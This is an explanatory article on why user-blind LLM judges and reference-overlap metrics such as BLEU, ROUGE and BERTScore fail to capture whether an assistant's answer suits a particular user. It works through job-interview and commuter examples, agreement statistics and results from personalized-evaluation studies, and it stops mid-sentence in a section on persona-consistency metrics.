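# Why generic LLM-judge and overlap metrics fall short for personalized evaluation of assistant responses

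## What does it mean to evaluate an answer for one user?

Personalized evaluation means judging how good an AI assistant's answer is for the particular person who asked. Most automatic evaluation is instead meant to show developers which of two models gives better answers in general, over thousands of requests, which human readers would be too slow and expensive to score. Two common methods are overlap metrics and LLM judges. An overlap metric, such as BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore, scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer that somebody wrote in advance. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to score an answer or to choose between answers. Neither method normally uses any information about the person who asked.

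Suppose two people ask an assistant, "How should I prepare for my job interview tomorrow?" One is applying for a first job, is nervous and has the whole evening free. The other is an experienced manager with ten minutes to spare. The assistant could give either of two competent answers. One is a walkthrough of about 900 words that explains what interviewers tend to ask, shows how to build a reply out of school or volunteer work, and gives advice on nerves. The other is a five-line checklist: reread the job posting, look up recent news about the company, pick two accomplishments with figures to back them up, prepare a question about the team, and check the route. Both answers are accurate, but the applicant would prefer the walkthrough because the checklist presupposes skills that a beginner lacks, while the manager would prefer the checklist and probably wouldn't finish the walkthrough.

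### A score with no place for the user

A user u makes a request x and receives an answer y. The user's valuation, q(x, y, u), is how good u considers the answer. An ordinary LLM judge computes a score s(x, y) from the request and the answer, while an overlap metric computes s(y, r) from the answer and a reference text r. Both are user-blind evaluators, meaning that they score a given answer the same no matter who asked.

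The applicant's q is higher for the walkthrough, and the manager's is higher for the checklist. But each answer's score, s(x, walkthrough) or s(x, checklist), is the same for both users. Whichever answer scores higher, the ranking is wrong for one of them, and a tie reflects neither user's preference. This is true however s is computed, so a more capable judge model has the same problem. Across a population, this limits how often a user-blind evaluator can be right, and the limit falls as opinion divides more evenly.

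With an overlap metric, the choice of reference text r determines whose preferences the score reflects. If the person who wrote r wrote a long guide, the walkthrough will tend to score higher. A reference written by the user u would bring u's preferences into the score, but a user who already has the ideal answer seldom needs to ask. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that no such reference exists for the new request. They define a score that also takes the user's history as input, where the history is a set of earlier tasks and what the user wrote for each.

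Facts about the user can also reach the evaluator through x. Had the manager typed "I have ten minutes and have done many of these", the two requests would differ, and a user-blind judge could score the checklist differently for each. The problem therefore arises with underspecified requests, which omit facts about the user or the purpose on which the best answer depends. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness may read well and still be unacceptable to someone with certain health conditions. The paper calls the evaluation of answers to such requests ill-posed, because an evaluator who lacks the missing facts has to assume them, and the verdict depends on those assumptions.

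### What users share and where they differ

Some aspects of quality don't depend on the user. A checklist that named the wrong company would be worse for anyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates general quality from personal fit. It is a benchmark for reward models, which developers train to score answers as a stand-in for human approval. Annotators rate every answer on three general qualities: factuality and correctness, relevance and instruction following, and helpfulness and harmlessness. They separately rate how well the answer meets criteria specific to one user. The benchmark then pairs an answer that a model wrote to satisfy those personal criteria with one that it wrote to avoid them. Both answers are meant to have high general quality. The walkthrough and the checklist are a pair of this kind.

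Malaviya and colleagues divide the user-specific side into the scope of the request (the answer's length, detail, tone, format and purpose) and attributes of the person, such as expertise, location, profession and age. The two job seekers differ in the length and depth of answer they need, but also in what they already know and what is relevant to their situation. For example, advice on drawing examples from school work is of no use to somebody with a career to draw on.

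The line between general and user-specific qualities is not sharp. Ma and colleagues count helpfulness as general and ask annotators whether a response is "genuinely useful", but what is useful may depend on the user. Safety has the same problem. People may all want an answer that does them no harm, but whether it will harm them depends on facts that differ from one person to the next, such as a heart condition. Truth is the clearest case of a shared standard. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evidence can settle a factual claim, whereas the question of whether a response is detailed enough or suitably cautious may have no single correct answer.

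Cao and colleagues also separate two steps that a single verdict runs together. In perception, a judge compares two answers on individual attributes such as clarity or detail. In prioritization, the judge weighs those attributes against each other. Two people can agree completely in perception and still choose differently. Say that everyone rates the walkthrough 5 out of 5 for guidance and 1 for speed of use, and the checklist 2 for guidance and 5 for speed. The applicant puts 80% of the weight on guidance, which gives the walkthrough 4.2 and the checklist 2.6. The manager puts 80% on speed and gets 1.8 and 4.4. A user-blind judge that weighs both equally arrives at 3.0 and 3.5 and recommends the checklist to all comers. For the applicant this is a case of criterion mismatch, a difference between the qualities an evaluator rewards, or their weights, and those the user cares about. (Real preferences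 need not add up so neatly. Cao and colleagues use a weighted sum of this sort to predict judges' choices, and they are careful to say that the weights describe behavior and not a judge's internal computation.)

A difference between users is also distinct from a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats human labels the way survey researchers treat questionnaire answers. It models the label an annotator believes is right as a shared component plus a stable personal deviation. Separate terms cover the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and momentary lapses from fatigue or distraction. Applied to answers, this means q(x, y, u) equals a common value for the pair (x, y) plus a deviation that belongs to u. Stability distinguishes this deviation from a lapse. The manager would still prefer the checklist next week, whereas a tired annotator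 who clicked the wrong button would reject that label on a second look. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) draws a similar distinction, defining subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths and separating it from annotators' errors. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for error is to average over many people, which removes personal deviations along with the lapses.

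### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Evaluators judge answers in two main formats. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer by itself, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers to the same request and names the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both, along with a variant in which the prompt includes a reference solution. The paper also describes a trade-off between the two formats. Pairwise judging can require many more judgments, since ten answers need ten pointwise scores but make 45 pairs, and a hundred answers make 4,950. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes.

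A judge that misses the differences between answers often gives them tied scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example in which four candidate answers to one request have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the pick is random and its expected quality is about 0.74. Asking the judge to compare answers in pairs produces fewer ties, but it still gives the judge no information about the user. Given only the request, a judge comparing the walkthrough with the checklist has to return the same winner for both people.

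### How researchers test an evaluator

An evaluator's scores are useful only if they track a judgment people care about. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to check this. Several people rate each item, and researchers merge their ratings into one "gold" label, then measure how often the judge's ratings match these labels.

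The simplest statistic is raw agreement, which Zheng and colleagues define as the probability that two randomly selected judges of different types agree on a randomly selected question. Whether a figure is good depends on how many verdicts are possible. Two judges who guess at random agree a third of the time if they can answer "first", "second" or "tie", and half the time if the researchers drop the ties.

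Lopsided labels raise the chance level further, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Take two raters who each mark 90 of 100 answers as acceptable. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they in fact agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the conventional scale that Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use, 0.22 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Gaps of this kind turn up in practice: in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), raw agreement between human and model ratings reached 79%, while kappa lay between 0.34 and 0.44.

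Two raters' scores can correlate highly without matching. Spearman's rank correlation replaces scores with ranks and measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point lower than a human does has a perfect rank correlation with that human but never gives the same score. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, also ignores this constant difference. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that systematically scores 0.3 points low and reaches a correlation of 0.95 with a kappa of only 0.45.

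A judge can also correlate well with people across a whole dataset without being good at ranking answers to the same request. Some requests get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a judge can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing between these requests. Landesberg splits each score into the average for its request and the answer's deviation from that average. The choice between the walkthrough and the checklist depends entirely on the deviations. For a user who wants the better of two answers to one question, the relevant test is therefore how well the judge ranks answers within a request.

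All these statistics compare the evaluator's output with a column of human labels, so any problem with the labels carries over to the statistics. Suppose that three annotators compare the walkthrough and the checklist. Two of them, who are in mid-career and short of time, choose the checklist, and the third agrees with the applicant. Merging the votes makes "checklist" the gold label, so a judge that picks it gets full credit and the third vote is lost. Kappa doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for chance agreement. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct, and give disagreement over helpfulness and length as an example. They point out that forcing each rater to select one option hides part of the problem, because a rater who finds both options reasonable cannot record that. They instead let raters mark every option they consider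 defensible.

### Whose judgment counts as ground truth

The natural ground truth for evaluating an answer for one user is that user's own verdict. Research on web search has long worked with this idea. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "gold" for labels from the person who had the need, and treats any departure from them by a third party, human or model, as an error. It calls queries alone "an impoverished representation of an information need". For example, the person who wrote the query "hubble telescope achievements" meant scientific achievements, so pages that dealt only with the telescope's shortcomings and repairs did not count as relevant. The test collection recorded that explanation, but an annotator who saw only the query might well have marked pages about the repairs as relevant.

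Thomas and colleagues argue that if labellers systematically misread what searchers want, additional labels from the same pool repeat the bias. Qiu and colleagues describe an "inferential gap" in human evaluation of personalized text, since outside annotators have to guess at the user's preferences. The gap is widest when annotators judge a state of the user, such as satisfaction or trust. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) studies the practice of having crowd workers or language models read a finished dialogue and rate such qualities.

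Researchers sometimes ask outsiders to imagine themselves in the user's place. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from people who had talked with a chatbot, then asked three others to rate some of the same conversations as if they were the users. They call the users' ratings "subjective" and the average of the outsiders' ratings "objective". The second label overstates what the average is, since it consists of three guesses about somebody else. An annotator given the same instruction but only the interview question would first have to decide which user to imagine.

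Recording one person's verdict instead of a consensus narrows the gap but doesn't always close it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can reproduce a particular evaluator's choices, scoring it against that evaluator's own verdicts. The ground truth therefore depends on u. But the evaluators were trained annotators reading conversations from an existing dataset, so u is the person who judged the answer, who may not be the person who wanted it.

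The user's own judgment is also an imperfect standard. Users misread answers and change their minds, as annotators do, and q(x, y, u) represents what a user values, which can differ from what is good for them. The nervous applicant might give top marks to a reassuring answer that contains bad advice. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to overrule the user on truth and safety, but has little besides the user's judgment to go on when assessing how long an answer should be or how much it should explain.

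## What do BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the two texts share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words. Researchers designed them for tasks where somebody has already written a good output: BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE for summaries, and BERTScore for translations and image captions.

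To illustrate how the metrics score responses, suppose a commuter who starts work at eight asks how to make the trip into town less miserable. The reference answer is "take the early train and avoid the crowds". Candidate A is "take the late train and avoid the crowds", and candidate B is "leave at dawn before it gets busy". B gives the advice this commuter needs, while A would make them late for work.

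### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It starts from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches) / (n-grams in the candidate)

"Clipped" means an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, a candidate consisting only of "the" repeated eight times would have a single-word precision of 8/8. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/8.

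Candidate A shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so p₁ = 7/8. It has seven two-word sequences, and all but "the late" and "late train" occur in the reference, so p₂ = 5/7. Precision keeps falling as n grows, to p₃ = 3/6 and p₄ = 2/5, because a single wrong word prevents every sequence that contains it from matching.

BLEU combines these precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

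BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The penalty is needed because precision alone favors fragments. The candidate "avoid the crowds" has perfect precision at every length it can reach, though it leaves out half the advice. If the candidate is at least as long as the reference, BP is 1. Otherwise it is

BP = exp(1 − |r| / |y|)

where |r| and |y| are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words. For three words against eight, BP is about 0.19. Candidate A has the same length as the reference, so its two-gram BLEU is the square root of 7/8 × 5/7, or about 0.79. The more usual four-gram version gives 0.59.

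Candidate B shares no words with the reference and scores zero. Even a fairly close paraphrase can score zero on four-gram BLEU, because one zero precision makes the whole product zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant ("smoothing") or by summing the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Researchers normally sum over a test set, which suits comparing two translation systems better than comparing two answers.

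### ROUGE

A good summary covers what matters in the original. Lin, in *ROUGE*, therefore divides by the length of the reference, which turns precision into recall:

ROUGE-N = (clipped n-gram matches) / (n-grams in the reference)

Candidate A and the reference have eight words each, so ROUGE-1 is 7/8 and ROUGE-2 is 5/7, the same as BLEU's precisions. The two measures give different scores when the lengths differ. For example, the fragment "avoid the crowds" has a single-word precision of 1 but a ROUGE-1 of 3/8.

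ROUGE-L doesn't fix the length of a match in advance. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall R is the length of the LCS divided by |r|, precision P is the same length divided by |y|, and the score combines them:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

A larger β gives recall more weight. For candidate A, the LCS is "take the train and avoid the crowds", which has seven words. R and P are both 7/8, so ROUGE-L is 0.875 whatever the value of β.

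Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the two-word sequence "the gunman" with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the candidate with the right meaning and 0.5 to the reversed one. But ROUGE-L treats every substitution alike. Changing "early" to "late" can reverse a piece of advice, yet it removes only one match, the same as changing "killed" to "kill", which hardly affects the meaning.

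| Score | A: "take the late train…" | B: "leave at dawn…" |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word precision | 7/8 | 0 |
| Two-word precision | 5/7 | 0 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.59 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.875 | 0 |

When users want answers of different lengths, the BLEU and ROUGE scores depend on the length the reference writer chose. Suppose the two job seekers' answers are a walkthrough of 900 words and a checklist of about 30. If the walkthrough is the reference, the checklist can match at most 30 of its 900 words, so its ROUGE-1 cannot exceed about 0.03. BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the checklist's score by exp(−29), which is effectively zero, whatever the checklist contains. If the checklist is the reference, the walkthrough's precision in BLEU cannot exceed about 0.03, but ROUGE-1 does not penalize the extra 870 words.

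### BERTScore

Matching exact words penalizes paraphrase. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). Instead of matching exact words, BERTScore compares embeddings, which are vectors that a neural language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The embeddings are contextual, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

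BERTScore computes the cosine similarity between every token of the reference and every token of the candidate. It then matches greedily: each token counts only its best match in the other text, even if another token has the same best match. This gives three scores:

R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity to any candidate token

P = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the best similarity to any reference token

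F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. A token that appears in a fraction f of the test set's reference sentences has weight −log f. Because raw scores tend to fall within a narrow range, the paper also describes rescaling them to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. With b = 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how candidates rank.

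BERTScore partly fixes the problem in the commuter example. Candidate B now earns credit because "dawn" is related in meaning to "early" and "busy" to "crowds", but probably not enough to score higher than A. Seven of A's eight words occur in the reference in the same positions. If their embeddings match almost perfectly, A's recall is close to 7/8 even if "early" has no similarity to anything in A. To beat that, B would need a higher average similarity with no words in common with the reference. "Early" and "late" also appear in similar contexts, which tends to make their embeddings similar, so A may lose very little for "late", the word that makes it bad advice.

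A better embedding model could reduce that error, but it would still miss that the commuter starts work at eight, because neither text includes that fact. A second commuter who starts at ten might be better off with A, but each candidate's BERTScore would be the same for both people.

### The evidence from translation and summaries

The reputation of all three metrics comes from the tasks researchers built them for, summarization and translation. Lin compared ROUGE with human scores from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarization evaluations in the early 2000s. On 100-word summaries of single documents from 2002, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L reached Pearson correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. On 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-L reached only 0.49 to 0.65, which may partly reflect the smaller samples. For translation from German into English, Zhang and colleagues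 report a correlation with human scores of 0.999 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.971 for BLEU across 16 systems.

These figures are correlations between the average scores of whole systems. A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still often give the higher score to the worse of two answers to one request. The human scores in Lin's comparison measured how much of a human-written summary each candidate covered. Since the human scores and the metric were both based on comparison with a reference, their agreement doesn't show that the reference was what a reader wanted.

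The assumption that good outputs resemble the reference became much harder to defend when researchers began using the metrics to evaluate conversation. A source sentence limits what its translation may contain, but a remark in conversation can have many good replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested the assumption in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They had 25 volunteers from a computer science department rate replies from 1 to 5 for how reasonable they were in context. The replies came from 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations on a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: a random one, one from each of three models, and one that a person wrote for the study. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the rest.

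On Twitter, two-gram BLEU was the best overlap metric, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the volunteers' ratings. ROUGE-L reached 0.12, which was not statistically significant, and three metrics that used an older kind of word embedding reached 0.21 to 0.23. On Ubuntu, no metric had a significant correlation, and two-gram BLEU's was 0.04. The ratings from two randomly chosen groups of volunteers correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets, so inconsistent ratings don't explain the metrics' low correlations.

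Liu and colleagues also found that replies whose length differed from the reference's by more than about six words had an average single-word BLEU of 0.10, against 0.17 for the others. The volunteers rated the two sets almost equally, at 2.57 and 2.66. The embedding metrics appeared to show statistically significant differences between weaker and stronger models, although they barely tracked human ratings. A significant difference between two models' scores is therefore poor evidence that people would notice any difference.

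The study was small, tested models that are now very old, and predates BERTScore by three years. Its volunteers had not taken part in the conversations, so it shows that overlap fails to predict what people in general consider a reasonable reply. Researchers later responded partly by developing conversation metrics that need no reference reply.

### One reference for one person

The paper by Liu and colleagues opens with an example that also bears on personal preference. John suggests a movie to a friend. In the reference reply, the friend declines, saying they hate "that stuff". In the model's reply, the friend agrees enthusiastically and mentions a film about Turing. The model's reply has a BLEU score of 0, which the paper presents as a failure of the metric because both replies are reasonable. But the two replies suit friends with different tastes. If the model is meant to answer for the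 friend who wrote the reference, its reply deserves a low score because it expresses the opposite taste.

It is easy to confuse variation in how an answer can be worded for one person with variation in what different people need. More references help with wording, and the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) recommends references that cover as many plausible outputs as possible, because this improves the correlation of automatic metrics with human judgments. But adding references can make a personalized evaluation less accurate, because a response may then score well by matching an answer that suits someone else.

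Suppose the test set gains a second reference, "take the late train and avoid the crowds", from the commuter who starts work at ten. With several references, ROUGE normally scores the candidate against each one and takes the maximum. Candidate A now matches a reference exactly and scores 1.0, even for the commuter who starts at eight. Lin also describes a version that sums the matches over all references, which favors a candidate close to the "consensus among reference summaries". This is sensible for a news summary, but with advice for two commuters it favors the words their answers share ("take the", "train and avoid the crowds"), and the word on which they differ has little effect on the score.

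A reference can represent one person's preferences only if the evaluation keeps it separate from other people's references. Researchers in personalized text generation do this by using each person's own writing as the reference for that person.

### The user's own writing as the reference

The LaMP benchmark applies this idea to short texts such as news headlines and the titles of scholarly papers. *LongLaMP* (2024) extends it to longer ones, including abstracts, product reviews and emails. A model receives a new task and earlier texts by user u, and the reference r_u is the text that u wrote for the task. The score becomes s(y, r_u). The same output can now score differently for two users with the same task, so the evaluation is no longer user-blind.

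Score differences on these benchmarks are often very small. In one comparison in *LongLaMP*, retrieving relevant earlier texts by the author raised ROUGE-L on abstracts from 0.221 to 0.242. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) proposes steering a model's internal activations toward a user's style. On LaMP headlines, this raised ROUGE-L from 0.0398 without personalization to 0.0411. If all generated and reference headlines had ten words, that gain would amount to one more matching word in every 77 headlines. The paper reports it as a 3.2% improvement, but the score doesn't show whether the extra word reflects the author's style or the article's subject.

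These benchmarks measure how closely a response resembles what the user would write. For a ghostwriting task, such as drafting an email in someone's name, that is a reasonable stand-in for quality, but an imperfect one because the user may want a better email than they would have written. For most other requests, the user reads the answer and never writes one. The nervous job applicant has no interview guide of their own to compare with the walkthrough, and their school essays would be poor evidence of how it should read. Users' writing matches their needs least when they ask in order to learn something.

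*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani) describes personalized question answering as relatively underexplored, mainly for lack of resources to train and evaluate such systems. Its benchmark covers questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Work on personalized writing still relies on the author's own text, even when an LLM is the judge. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) have an LLM judge compare generated text with the author's own text as the ground truth.

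### Do the metrics detect personalization?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* that even where a user's own text exists, an overlap metric cannot separate similarity due to the user from similarity due to the topic, because it returns a single score. They propose AuPEL, in which an LLM judge makes three pairwise comparisons. For quality, it chooses the more fluent and cohesive text. For relevance, it also receives the task. For personalization, it receives examples of the user's writing and chooses the text that the same author more likely wrote.

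The researchers tested AuPEL on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and company emails. They trained four sizes of T5, a Google language model, on users' writing and generated texts with each. They measured accuracy against an "assumed truth" rather than verdicts from the users themselves. They assumed that the user's actual text is better than the output of the 11-billion-parameter T5, which is better than that of the 3-billion-parameter version. AuPEL agreed with this order more often than trained annotators did, by 13 to 22%. BLEU and ROUGE, which the researchers could use only to compare the two models' outputs, were generally less accurate than the annotators. On clothing reviews, the annotators and the overlap metrics were both barely better than chance.

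Averaged over all the datasets, BLEU, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also ranked the T5 model with 770 million parameters below the one with 220 million. The larger model's BLEU score, for example, was 4.89 out of 100, and the smaller model's was 5.19. This counts against the metrics only if the larger model wrote better for these users. It may have, but its personalization won only 56% of AuPEL's comparisons on book reviews and lost 38%, with the rest ties. Checking whether a metric ranks larger models higher also tests how well it measures general ability, at least as much as how well it measures personal fit.

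A separate experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of the user's writing history. Wang and colleagues gave the largest T5 model another person's history and kept everything else the same. In AuPEL's comparisons, the version with the user's own history won 68% on personalization, but only 54% on quality and 56% on relevance. So the judge did respond to information about the user. But its criterion was still authorship, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have preferred to read the result.

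*ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) keeps the user's text as the reference but compares it with the output differently. A language model extracts small units of content, called aspects, from both texts, along with the evidence for each. It then matches the aspects and compares the matched ones for content and writing style. Annotators compared 100 pairs of outputs with the reference text. Agreement with the annotators, where random guessing would score 0.50, was 0.47 for BLEU, 0.50 for ROUGE-L, 0.59 for BERTScore, 0.69 for the LLM judge G-Eval and 0.74 for ExPerT.

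That is the most direct evidence that overlap metrics fail on personalized text, but it probably exaggerates the failure. The researchers chose pairs on which the metrics disagreed, so the figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary pairs. With only 100 pairs, the difference between G-Eval and ExPerT is also within sampling error. The annotators were not the users who wrote the prompts. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that only those users can reliably assess the output, but say it is infeasible to bring the same people back for every study.

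*MIRROR* (2026) uses a similar method because an output may express the same preference in different words. It computes content recall as the share of the reference's aspects that the candidate expresses, and content precision as the share of the candidate's aspects that the reference supports. For the commuter, suppose the reference has three aspects: go by train, go early, and avoid crowds. Candidate A expresses all but the early start and candidate B all but the train, so both have a recall of 2/3. Candidate B has higher precision because the reference supports everything in B but not A's late departure. B, the right candidate, therefore scores slightly higher, but only because the reference came from somebody with the same working hours.

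### A stronger result for word overlap

BLEU did better in a broader comparison, *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025), which built 636 test cases from eight kinds of writing, including emails, blogs, news and short stories. Each case tested whether a metric could identify which of two texts was closer in style to a reference by a given author. The easiest setting paired a text by that author with one by someone else in a different kind of writing. A harder setting used two authors of the same kind of writing. In the hardest, a model wrote both texts in response to the same request, once with a sample of the author's writing in its prompt and once without. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

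| Metric | Different kinds of writing | Same kind, different authors | Personalized or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| gpt-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

The two judges, gpt-4.1 and o4-mini, are OpenAI models from 2025. In the hardest setting, which is closest to practical use, gpt-4.1's lead over BLEU was within the margin of error, and BLEU scored higher than o4-mini. A majority vote among BLEU, two versions of ROUGE and two style-embedding metrics scored 0.682, about the same as gpt-4.1, without calling a large model.

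Jangra and colleagues offer two explanations for BLEU's strength. First, long texts contain many of an author's frequent words and phrases for BLEU to match, and it did worse where the references were short. Second, the model that wrote the texts may have seen the source datasets in training, which could have produced superficial overlap with the references. A model given a sample of an author's writing may also fail to imitate it, in which case even a perfect judge of style could choose the "wrong" text.

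The experiment tests recognition of style, so it doesn't contradict the finding that overlap is a poor guide to good replies. A metric could identify every text that resembles the manager's emails without showing whether the manager wanted a checklist. The paper's small study of human raters also suggests that similarity differs from usefulness. Raters' agreement was 0.78 on which text was closer in content and 0.64 on style, but only 0.40 on which would be more useful for copy-editing.

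### Where overlap metrics are worth using

The original argument for these metrics was that they take less work than human evaluation, and it still applies. Lin mentions that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries at one conference would have taken more than 3,000 hours. BLEU and ROUGE require only counting, and BERTScore uses a model far smaller than a typical LLM judge. With fixed settings, they give the same texts the same score every time, so a developer can rerun them after every change and trace a change in the score to a change in the output. An LLM judge's results can also change with the wording of its prompt. When Jangra and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, its average accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.51.

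A repeatable score can still be an unreliable guide to which model is better. Wang and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from their test cases and checked whether both samples led to the same conclusion about two models. AuPEL was consistent more than 90% of the time with 75 to 100 cases. Some overlap metrics needed about five times as many cases to reach a similar level. Using more cases is often worthwhile when each one costs almost nothing, but it doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong quality.

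Overlap is most informative when the task allows little variation in wording. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BLEU may work better for a system that plans what to convey before writing the sentence, because few sentences fit the plan. In personalized writing, the same reasoning applies to a fixed sign-off, a company's required disclaimer or a phrase the user has asked the assistant to keep. The wording is already set in these cases, so a departure from it is usually a mistake.

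## Do metrics made for conversation come closer to the user?

Metrics made for conversation use more evidence than overlap metrics do. Dialogue metrics score a reply using the preceding conversation, persona-consistency metrics compare it with a written profile, and satisfaction estimators are based on the user's next message. Only satisfaction estimators use the real user's reaction, and they usually interpret it with the same rubric for every user.

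### Scoring a reply from the conversation

An early attempt to replace word overlap was ADEM, a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a reply. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, designed it to take three inputs: the conversation so far, a reference reply and the candidate reply. An encoder turns these into vectors c, r and y, and the score is

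score = (cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α) / β

where α and β are constants that put the initial scores between 1 and 5. The score is high when the candidate's vector lines up with those of the conversation and the reference, after the matrices M and N have transformed it. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the squared difference between the score and a human rating. The encoder learns separately, by predicting the next turn in conversations.

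Crowd workers rated 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations for appropriateness. On 616 replies held out from training, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for two-gram BLEU. A version that compared the candidate reply only with the conversation still reached 0.36, so the reference reply added fairly little. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that a change as simple as reversing the word order could make ADEM's scores go wrong.

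ADEM's training data had only one rating per reply, so it could not show whether people would disagree about a reply. If half of people would rate a reply 5 and the other half would rate it 1, the best prediction under a squared-error loss is 3, a rating none of them would give. Raters also tended to favor short replies, which are often generic enough to fit any conversation, so Lowe and colleagues rebalanced the data to stop ADEM from using length to predict ratings. That is sensible for small talk on Twitter, but much of the two job seekers' disagreement is about length.

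Later metrics did not need the reference. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) measures several qualities separately, including naturalness, interest and fit with the context, and lets developers choose how to combine them. The measures use RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict hidden words, and need no human ratings for training. To test the metric, dialogue researchers rated 660 replies, with three raters for each. USR's Spearman correlation with their ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on one dataset and 0.48 on the other, compared with 0.72 and 0.66 between the raters themselves.

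Mehri and Eskenazi gave the raters a rigid definition of "interesting" because some people find football interesting and others don't. This makes the labels more consistent by removing the kind of difference that personalized evaluation needs to capture. The raters still differed in how they judged overall quality. By the researchers' estimates, one emphasized naturalness and another the use of background knowledge. They suggest tailoring their metric, USR, to individuals as future work. Its adjustable weights would allow this in principle, but someone would first have to estimate each user's weights.

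FED, another metric that Mehri and Eskenazi published in 2020, scores a reply by predicting reactions to it. It uses a conversation model, DialoGPT, to compute how probable various next messages are. A reply scores well for interest if an enthusiastic message is more probable than a complaint of boredom. But the prediction comes from patterns in many people's conversations, so it reflects a typical reaction rather than that of the person asking.

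ADEM, USR and FED are therefore user-blind, although the conversation they take as input may mention facts about the user. Both the walkthrough and the checklist are coherent, relevant replies to the interview question.

### Checking a reply against a profile

Persona-grounded dialogue adds a profile to the input. In the PersonaChat dataset, crowd workers held conversations while each following a persona, which is a short list of statements such as "I have two cats". A persona-consistency metric checks a reply y against each statement pⱼ in the profile with a natural-language-inference model. Developers train this model on pairs of sentences that people have labeled according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A common version of the score adds up the verdicts:

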